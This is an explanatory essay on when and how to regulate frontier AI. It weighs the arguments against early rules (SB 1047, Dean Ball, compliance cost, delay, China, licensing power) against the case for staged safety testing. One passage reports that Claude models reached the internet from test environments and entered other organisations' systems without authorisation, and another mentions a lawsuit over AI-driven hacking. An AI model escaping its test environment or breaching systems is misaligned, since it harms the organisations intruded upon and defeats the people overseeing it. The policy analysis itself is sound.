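# Regulating frontier AI early: what rules cost, and the case for staged safety testing

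## What the dispute is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, draft a contract and answer a question about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. A small number of companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Which models count as frontier changes as newer ones surpass them, and a model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary now.

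This is a problem for anyone drafting a law, because a law needs a fixed category. Drafters have mostly used a proxy instead, such as a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model) or the size of the developer. A draft bill that members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026 would cover companies with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

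The dispute is over when governments should regulate frontier AI models and how much the rules should cover. Early regulation means binding rules adopted before the harm they address has occurred or is well understood. Some people think that regulating frontier models early, or too broadly, does more harm than good. Others want staged safety testing, in which required tests grow stricter as a model becomes more capable or reaches more users, and release depends on the results. Opponents of early rules still accept a role for law, and mostly point to laws that already exist. Supporters of testing mostly want models released once they pass.

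### Before release or after harm

A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved the drug. This is an ex ante rule, which a product must meet before release. A manufacturer can sell a new toaster without a government agency's approval, but if it catches fire, the owner can sue and a regulator can force a recall. Lawsuits and recalls are ex post rules, which apply after harm occurs. Ex ante review makes patients wait for every medicine, including the ones that turn out to be fine. Under ex post rules, a bad toaster may have to start a fire before the law does much about it.

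The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that the law should treat AI much as it treats ordinary consumer products. The think tank says negligence and product liability law already cover AI systems that injure people, consumer-protection statutes cover false claims about what a product can do, and civil-rights law forbids biased hiring decisions whether a manager or an algorithm makes them.

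People are already using that route. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute and argue that the AI's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. It is not yet clear how courts will treat such claims. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and cited doubt about which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

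Ex post rules also need a victim who can trace the harm and a defendant who can pay for it, as there usually are after a kitchen fire. Much of the pressure for ex ante rules arises because the worst outcomes people fear from AI might meet neither condition.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of when to regulate. While a technology is young, people can still change how it develops, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. If they wait, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

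*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but changing course is hard because many other technologies have grown up around the car, and altering one means altering the rest.

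Supporters and opponents of early regulation both cite the same dilemma, which on its own favours neither side. If a technology's effects are hard to foresee, a rule written today will probably address the wrong problem. But a government that waits for proof may find that hospitals, banks and its own offices already run on the model it wants to restrict, which is a problem if entrenched technologies are hard to change.

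Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning ones where a mistake can be found quickly and at little expense, does little damage in the meantime, and is inexpensive to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to leave out most of what he recommended. The advice applies to rules as well as to technologies. A rule with an expiry date is easier to correct than a permanent agency, and a model is easier to withdraw when a hundred security teams are using it than when a hundred million people are.

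Croy was not persuaded, because being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be impossible. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have decided how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy answered that some technologies are more predictable than others. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908, and the sensible amount of caution depends on where a technology sits between those extremes. For frontier AI, it seems more useful to ask how much testers can already see and how fast that is improving.

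### Four policies under one name

"AI regulation" can mean at least four things, and people often attack one of them while their opponents defend another.

| Policy | What a developer must do | Can the government stop a release? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rules on all AI uses | Meet requirements that vary with the use, from hiring software to medical devices | For some uses | The European Union's AI Act |
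| Transparency duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No | California's SB 53 |
| Required tests without a power to block | Have the model tested and hand over the results | No | In part, President Biden's 2023 executive order |
| Licensing | Get government permission before release | Yes | The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill |

Testing and licensing overlap, because a government can require tests and also keep the power to intervene. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime and a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, as government testing with a power to block. A licence differs from a power to block in what happens if officials do nothing, since a model that needs a licence cannot go ahead without their approval, whereas a model subject only to a power to block can go ahead unless they stop it.

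The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI is a large collection of different methods, so any rule for "AI" will be too broad or too narrow. This is a strong objection to broad rules, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers the largest models of half a dozen companies. The think tank also objects that compliance costs are largely fixed and so burden small firms most, which is true of any rule without a size limit but mostly irrelevant to one that starts at $500 million in revenue. The fear that officials will play favourites applies to licensing and to any power to block releases, but hardly to a duty to publish a document. Transparency duties are instead criticised as too weak, because a company can disclose a danger and still release the model.

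Arguments for regulating AI also don't carry over from one kind of rule to another. Evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon is a reason to test that model, but not to regulate software that sorts job applications. The think tank makes a similar distinction, arguing against state laws while accepting that existential risks are a matter for Congress. Someone could accept its whole case against fifty sets of state rules and still favour a single federal test.

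### The costs, and the harm on the other side

"Too costly" also has several meanings. Compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends to meet a rule. The cost of delay is the benefit people lose because a product arrives later than it would have. For example, a hospital's security team might get a model in June that it could have used in March to find holes in its software. Because nobody is billed for this loss, it rarely appears in anyone's accounts. A rule can also reduce the number of new firms. Customers bear that loss, which can be large even where compliance spending looks small, since a company that never started spent nothing.

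Another worry is that an official who can delay a release could do so to punish a critic, to help a friend, or for some other reason unrelated to safety. This worry applies even without a formal licensing law. In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Without access to the thresholds, a small company cannot tell whether officials are applying them evenly.

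It matters which drawback an opponent of a rule has in mind, because each has its own remedy. An exemption for small firms protects new entrants but does not reduce delay. A deadline for an official decision limits delay, though a biased official can still meet it. Published criteria and a right of appeal help against bias but add paperwork.

The other side of the dispute concerns the harm that the rules aim to prevent. The House draft of June 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage. No frontier model has yet caused harm on that scale, but lesser harm has already occurred. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases that Anthropic reported in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and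 got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

Evidence about the cost of regulation is not evidence about harm, or vice versa. A cheap rule may prevent no harm, and a test required by law may miss a real danger. Any test can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which holds back a safe model, and a missed danger, which lets a dangerous one through. Unless the test itself improves, a stricter pass mark reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Much of the disagreement is about how serious each kind of error is.

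### From the licensing proposals to December 2026

- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposes to a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most capable models.
- July 2023: Seven companies promise the Biden White House that they will ensure products are safe before release and accept third-party oversight. Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* notes that the agreements do not settle who will hold them to it.
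- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on AI. It applies mainly to the government itself, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, but developers of the largest models must also report safety-test results.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
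- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on the first day of the new term.
- July 2025: The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws.
- January 2026: California's transparency law, SB 53, takes effect.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order setting up voluntary review of frontier models before release, 17 months after abolishing Biden's version, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out. The same month the government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models for a time.
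- August 2026: The White House and the developers agree on the terms of review and keep them private.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- December 2026: The signatories accept their first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for a board review. Three federal bills with a power to block dangerous models are now before Congress.

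The 2025 moratorium was an attempt at federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Senators reworked it into a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Supporters of preemption point to the more than 1,000 AI bills that the International Center for Law & Economics counts in state legislatures. They also cite the "learning period" that Congress gave commercial spaceflight in 2004, when it restricted new safety rules for the young industry. Later preemption proposals have been smaller or more conditional. The House draft of June 2026 would override state laws on model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes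 a September draft that pairs preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models.

President Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*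 (2026) notes that it states no penalty for a company that ignores it, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the December deadlines do not specify when the auditors must finish. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What evidence there is

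Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment, because that would require releasing the same frontier models in two identical countries, one with required tests and one without. Researchers have only partial substitutes. Economists use models to calculate when waiting is better than acting, given assumptions about how fast people learn and how far they can reverse a mistake, but those assumptions may not fit AI. Other researchers use statistics from other regulated industries to measure how rules affected patents, product launches or the number of firms. Their results describe real events, but applying findings about medicines to AI requires judgement beyond the statistics.

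Case histories of aviation, nuclear power, gene technology and the internet show how rules produced their effects and in what order, but there are few of them, and anyone can pick the one that supports their view. The AI laws already in force give the most direct evidence on compliance cost but little on prevention, because there is no record of a disaster that didn't happen. Governments have also cut off access to models, as in Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023 and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. These cases show how officials use that power under pressure, but they differ too much to establish a pattern. The most relevant evidence on the case for staged testing comes from testing and from limited release, where a developer gives a model to a chosen group before the public. These results can show whether testers find dangers in time for anyone to act on them,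 but not how many dangers every test has missed.

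## The argument that early rules do more harm than good

Opponents of early AI rules have seven main arguments, most of which came up in 2024 during the fight over California's SB 1047. The bill is a good test case because its central duties were fairly narrow: they applied to very expensive models, and developers didn't need government approval to release them. An argument that fails against SB 1047 will probably be weak against other narrow rules too.

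### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that spent over $10 million training such a model further could also fall under the bill.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a largely unsupervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

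Before release, SB 1047 required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could sue for a court order and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. SB 1047 therefore fell between requiring tests and giving the state the power to block a release, because a judge would decide whether to block it.

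The bill also contained identity checks on data-centre customers, protection for whistleblowers, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill since its first draft, called it sweeping in his Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What Comes After SB 1047?* and complained that the data-centre checks had barely come up in public debate. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quotes three supporters, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who called it "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. Both descriptions seem fair, because the bill proposed a long list of new institutions but placed duties on each developer that were modest for a company spending $100 million on a model.

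Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message, reprinted in full on the blog thezvi, contains surprisingly little of the case for waiting. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill focused only on the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other experts to help work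 out better guardrails.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi and supported SB 1047, did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He noted that Newsom had worried weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and argued that a bill that also covered small models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. His more substantial reply was that rules on particular uses cannot contain a generally capable model, because people will use a public model for whatever it can do. Ball welcomed the veto but shared the worry about what might replace the bill. California already required its contractors to document their uses of generative AI, and he thought a whole economy run that way would be miserable. A prominent supporter and a prominent critic of the bill therefore agreed that broad rules on uses would be worse than SB 1047.

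### Lawmakers do not yet know what form the risks will take

Ball himself objected that the bill came too early. He argued that a rule has to describe the danger it guards against, and that in 2024 nobody could describe this one well enough. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written while the bill was pending, he proposed waiting until someone had clearly demonstrated that models could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers could then write a bill that fitted the actual risk, and the evidence would probably push Congress to act, which he thought better than leaving regulation to one state.

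Anyone who rejects waiting, Ball wrote, has to believe three things together:

1. Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be out of control. Someone might release the first of them openly, their developers might guard them badly, makers of open models might quickly copy and release them, or a malicious group might train its own.
3. Governments will do nothing while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

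He found the jump the most believable of these. A model that becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack could suddenly do a great deal of damage, since the damage depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He thought government indifference was very unlikely. He wanted evidence such as a model that could give real help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, and said he would not necessarily be shocked if it arrived soon.

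The problem with this argument is that someone can support early rules without believing all three claims, if they think the combination is likely enough to be worth insuring against. If they give each claim an even chance and treat the three as independent, the chance that all are true is one in eight. Those numbers are invented, and Ball would put them far lower, but people buy insurance against much smaller chances of much smaller losses. Whether to wait depends on how much harm the rule would do as well as on how likely the bad case is.

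Ball soon got his evidence, or something he took as close to it. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that it had changed things significantly, because superhuman coding or mathematics now looked close. Better relations with the bill's supporters had also helped, and by then he backed the bill's successor, SB 53. He also pointed out that nothing catastrophic had happened in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is some evidence that waiting did little harm, though one year without a disaster is not much to go on when even worried people expect such disasters to be rare.

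Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, gave what is probably the best reply. He argued that building a regulator takes time, so a government that starts when the danger is already visible may act too late. A rule adopted a little early can be tested and revised, and the technology will never stop changing. Ball answered with the example of continual learning, an AI system's ability to pick up new skills while in use. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a very large short-term memory, in which case the risks would stay much as they are. Or they might let the model rewrite its own internal parameters as it works, which he thought would call for quite different rules. He did not want to commit to either path.

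This objection applies only in part to required tests, because they are meant to find out what a model can do. Testers can check whether a model can break into a hospital's network without a theory of how it learns, but their results are reliable only if the released model stays the same as the one they tested, and a model that rewrites itself might not. The argument from ignorance is strongest against broad rules, which have to anticipate thousands of uses, and against licensing, where an official has to decide in advance what counts as safe. It barely applies to transparency rules. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball treats disclosure and whistleblower protection as exceptions to waiting because they help in almost any future.

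### Rules outlive the facts behind them

Opponents of early rules doubt that a government could pass a rule now and fix it later. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argues that a law is very hard to amend or remove once passed, because special interests defend the status quo and legislators defend their reputations. If AI changes every few months and statutes change every decade or so, the law will soon describe outdated technology.

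Ball argues that "regulation invites path dependency". He told 80,000 Hours that he first came into the field to defend open models, which anyone can download and run. If a few AI companies grow enormously powerful, widely available open models might keep them in check. A rule written with closed models in mind could make open release impractical, and the companies would be entrenched by the time anyone noticed the loss. He admitted that open models might also turn out to be a terrible idea, but his point was that a law could settle the question by accident.

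Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a rule becoming outdated, and Ball expects them to "age really poorly". One reason is that training gets cheaper. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites an estimate that matching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. At that rate, a model as capable as one that cost $100 million would cost about $10 million two years later and fall well outside SB 1047. Reasoning models cause a different problem because much of their ability comes from computation done while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

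SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by having a state agency reset the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the $100 million floor would have been adjusted only for inflation, so it would have risen while the cost of any given capability fell. The bill would still have covered the biggest new models, but it would have missed cheaper ones with the same abilities a year or two later.

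There are better designs. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British AI policy, suggest a threshold that moves with the field, such as one covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. They would add other measures, such as how many users a model has and whether it shows dangerous capabilities. Ball has proposed regulating companies by their research and development spending instead of by model size. Companies already track this spending for tax purposes, and because it is deductible, they are more inclined to overstate it than to hide it.

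These repairs answer most of the complaint about thresholds, but they help little with a law that lists requirements use by use, because each item can go out of date separately. A licensing agency is hard to undo because it has staff, a budget and companies that have adapted to it. Transparency laws also go out of date (SB 53 kept a compute threshold despite Ball's efforts), but an outdated duty to publish a document does less damage than an outdated ban.

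### Compliance costs favour large firms

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that state AI laws weigh more heavily on small firms, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of their revenue. If complying with a rule costs every firm $2 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue pays 0.2% of it and a company with $10 million pays 20%. The center adds that a firm selling nationwide must follow whichever state's rule is strictest on each point. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that large companies often lobby for regulation because they know their smaller rivals cannot afford it. In its view, rules based on model size or computing power inherently favour large companies.

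That last claim seems backwards, because small developers fall below the threshold. SB 1047 exempted any newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, so a start-up training a $5 million model would not have had to file anything. The revenue limit in the House draft of June 2026 would exempt that start-up too. A company with enough money to compete at the frontier has already raised far more than an auditor would charge.

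Even with exemptions, large developers can pass on their compliance costs, so a small firm building on their models pays more or loses access. National Law Review cites a study of this pattern in medical implants, where invention fell after suppliers of a raw material faced more lawsuits. Large developers may also help write the tests, and they will presumably prefer tests they already pass. These objections are much weaker than the original one, which still holds against broad rules because a hospital or a ten-person hiring firm would have to comply with them.

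### Delay withholds benefits from people who never find out

Officials will face an inquiry if they approve a dangerous model, but they will probably hear nothing if they hold back a safe one, because the people who would have gained from it don't know what they missed. If those are the incentives, even honest and competent officials will be too cautious. The Cato Institute lists self-driving cars, healthcare tools and cyberdefence among the things a slow regulator could delay. It also cites forecasts of what AI could add to American GDP over a decade, which range from 1 or 2% to 15%.

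However, those forecasts are a poor guide to the losses from a safety test, because a 30-day review delays one new model, not AI as a whole. Hospitals and call centres go on using the previous model, so they lose only a month of the new model's improvements. That loss is likely to be small for most office work but could be large for security teams, which is one reason people propose giving them access first.

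In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explains that developers recover a large part of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. He also argues that investors are paying for enormous data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world, and that this assumption fails if the government lets only a hundred companies use a model.

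This is a serious point, but the loss depends on whether rivals have to wait too. If every leading developer goes through the same 30-day review, each one's profitable months start later but also end later, because competing models are delayed as well. Each company still pays interest on its investment and loses some sales, but its lead is not a month shorter. The damage is much worse when some developers wait longer than others, or when nobody knows how long the delay will last.

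Abiri answers the delay argument with the history of drug approval. The median review time for new medicines in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge fees and committed it to deadlines. The example shows that funding and deadlines can make a regulator much faster, but even a fast review adds delay, and ten months would be a very long time in AI. The delay argument applies most strongly to a licensing system without a deadline, much less to a required test with a short fixed deadline, and least to publishing a safety framework, which causes almost no delay.

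### Development moves abroad, or China gains

According to the race argument, if the United States slows its developers down and China does not, China will get the most powerful AI first, and with it an advantage in trade and war. The Cato Institute expects American rules to put the country at a disadvantage without changing how the technology evolves, because good open models are free to download.

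Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation* in reply to this argument. Abiri accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation would serve it only if a temporary burst of speed produced a lasting lead, safety rules slowed developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighed the new dangers created by going fast.

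On the first of these, Abiri's main evidence is how quickly the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gap narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Knowledge spread through published research, open models and employees changing jobs.

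Someone who believes in the race could use the same evidence to argue against delay. If the American lead is only a few months, a one-month delay uses up a large share of it. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how much a short lead is worth. Abiri thinks it is worth little, because the rival soon has the same dangerous capabilities. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, so that a three-month lead grows instead of shrinking, will think every week matters. Past benchmark gaps can't settle whether the lead would grow, because they come from a period when people still did most of the research.

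China regulates generative AI, and its experience gives some evidence of how much rules slow developers down. Since August 2023, providers there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the public. Abiri reports that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months, but that most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese developers closed most of the measured gap under this form of pre-release review. They might have moved faster without it, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that any such rule means losing the race.

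Abiri's suggestion that regulation generally speeds up innovation is less convincing. Some of the evidence comes from a company's own account of how it handles data, and some from British financial start-ups that went through a supervised trial scheme. Firms that enter and complete such a scheme may well have been stronger to begin with.

Companies might also leave a country with strict rules, or keep their best models out of it. Ritchie and colleagues take this seriously for Britain, whose market is small enough for a developer to abandon. The same threat against the United States, or even California, is harder to believe. They also distinguish developing AI from adopting it, which the race argument tends to conflate. Competition limits what developers can charge, so most of the economic value of AI may go to the people and firms that use it. A country that wants growth should therefore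 worry mainly about obstacles to adoption, such as unclear data-protection rules or slow public procurement, and much less about whether a handful of developers have to run safety tests.

That is a good reason to treat broad rules on uses as the harmful kind. Rules on developers can also affect adoption, though, because nobody can adopt a model that its developer refuses to offer in their country. A narrow test would affect the race only if it were slow or drove a developer out.

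### The power to block releases can serve other ends

Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, another think tank, worries less about delay than about the leverage that approval rules give the government. If a company cannot earn anything from a model until the government agrees, the government can ask for almost anything in return. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, imagines officials first asking whether a model will help build cyberweapons, and a later administration using the same power to ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

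Loesel's example is the Chinese registration system, which Abiri uses to show that regulation need not stop progress. According to Loesel, the system began as a light registration requirement but became a licence when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety. Abiri's point about speed and Loesel's point about power can both be right, because a censor can work quickly.

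Loesel wanted Washington to rely on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. That week, Ball and a co-author had similarly proposed that developers share important new models with the center a few weeks before launch. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Ball called President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary review a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and thought classifying the details was egregious. Dave Kasten, another commentator on AI policy, thought the 30-day review was a reasonable compromise. He worried more about what companies do with powerful models internally before the government hears of them.

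By the end of the month, after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Ball considered himself proved right. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the country now had licensing in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* includes his complaint that officials had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Ball has an interest in the matter, since he announced in June that he would join OpenAI in July to run a new policy team (Ball, *That Untravell'd World*, 2026).

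By 2026 Ball had moved a long way from simply asking California to wait. He had accepted a transparency law, proposed early testing by agreement, and argued for private auditors that the government would supervise much as it supervises banks. But he opposed requiring official permission, especially on secret terms.

The strongest reply to the fear of arbitrary power is that the government already has that power. Ball made this point himself in 2024. He noted in Hyperdimensional that under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, federal officials could seize a laboratory's computers and even its office furniture. He also wrote that when the government feels threatened "it tends to lash out aggressively". He meant this as reassurance that waiting was safe, because officials would act in time. It is less reassuring after June 2026. If officials will intervene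 anyway when a model frightens them, a statute with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal limits what they can do. SB 1047, for example, would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge.

The objection is therefore a strong reason to oppose licensing and any blocking power that rests on an official's judgement. It also counts against voluntary tests when the consequences of refusing them are unstated. It is a weak reason to oppose a required test with public criteria and court review, and an even weaker reason to oppose a duty to publish.

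### Existing law already covers most harms

The Cato Institute agrees with the International Center for Law & Economics that existing law is mostly enough, and National Law Review adds contract, privacy and intellectual property law to the rules that already apply. On this view, a new AI statute would mostly duplicate old ones, which judges can adapt as cases come in.

This argument seems right for ordinary harms, or at least it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new law. A special AI law may do little for job applicants who can already sue over a biased algorithm, and it may add paperwork for everyone else.

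The argument gets weaker as the harm gets bigger. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it could lose. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage will pay at most a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster, and no payment can undo deaths. The person who misuses the model may not care about being sued at all. On 80,000 Hours, Ball mocked the idea of relying on lawsuits against a terrorist who starts a pandemic, saying he looked forward to "suing them". He concluded that the AI company also has a responsibility to reduce well-known risks, although he generally favors liability for harms that nobody predicted.

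The defenders of existing law concede much of this. Cato claims only that existing law covers "much of" the downside, and the International Center for Law & Economics leaves existential risk to Congress. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so it aimed mostly at the harms that courts handle worst. Existing law is therefore a strong reason to avoid broad rules on AI uses, but not much of an objection to tests or licences that deal only with catastrophes. A transparency duty arguably helps the courts, because an injured person can check what the company knew.

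### What the whole case needs to succeed against narrow tests

In its narrowest form, the proposal would require half a dozen companies to have their largest models tested for a short list of catastrophic abilities. The pass marks would be public, testing would have to finish within a few weeks, and the government would need a court order to stop a release. Ball asked supporters of SB 1047 to write down everything their position required them to believe, and it is only fair to ask the same of people who would reject this narrower proposal.

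One argument against requiring safety tests early is that the requirement would achieve almost nothing. The tests might miss the dangers that matter, or voluntary testing might already find everything compulsory tests would. Dangerous abilities might also appear gradually enough for lawmakers to see them and then pass a sensible rule in time. Events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on that last possibility. The government did react quickly, as Ball had predicted, but by Ball's own account it had no clear idea what it was asking for.

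The other way is to show that even this proposal would have large downsides. Small firms are exempt, so the compliance argument is weak here. A few weeks' delay would have to do more harm than it is expected to prevent, which is possible if the tests rarely find anything and each new model is far better than the last. The China argument would succeed only if the rival were just weeks behind and those weeks brought some lasting advantage.

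Perhaps the opponents' best argument is that a narrow rule will not stay narrow. Legislators would add more harms to the list after each scandal, the deadline would slip, and officials would use the threat of a court order to get other things they wanted. The history of the Chinese registry makes this easy to imagine, and careful drafting cannot rule it out. But opponents also have to show that this is more likely with a statute than without one, and in June 2026 the United States ended up with what Ball called a licensing system even though Congress had never voted for one.

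## The argument for staged safety testing, and how it would work

Most defenders of existing law concede that courts deal badly with catastrophes. Supporters of staged testing build on this point, arguing that a frontier model could do harm too large or too fast to put right afterwards, and that its developer would bear only part of the loss. Few models could do such harm, so the government can test those few and leave other developers alone.

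Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that the abilities spread as others copy, steal or rebuild the model. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The standards would include a risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring afterwards.

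The choice between testing before release and acting after harm depends most on how a model's abilities spread. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a foreign intelligence service has stolen. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open models and weaker for those that stay on their developers' servers, though even these can do plenty of damage before anyone notices.

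Competition is a reason to make the tests compulsory. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses part of its lead, while most of the safety benefit goes to people other than its customers. If every rival has to wait too, most of that disadvantage disappears. Amodei also argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because one careless company can put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

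All of this assumes that testers can find a danger in time, which is a question of evidence and not of principle.

### Why Anthropic waited until June 2026

Anthropic's reasoning bears on both sides of the dispute because the company first accepted the argument for waiting and later said it was time to stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why the company had not asked for binding rules earlier. He cited the Collingridge dilemma and the old complaint that regulators lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might itself act dangerously, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then was likely to impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers.

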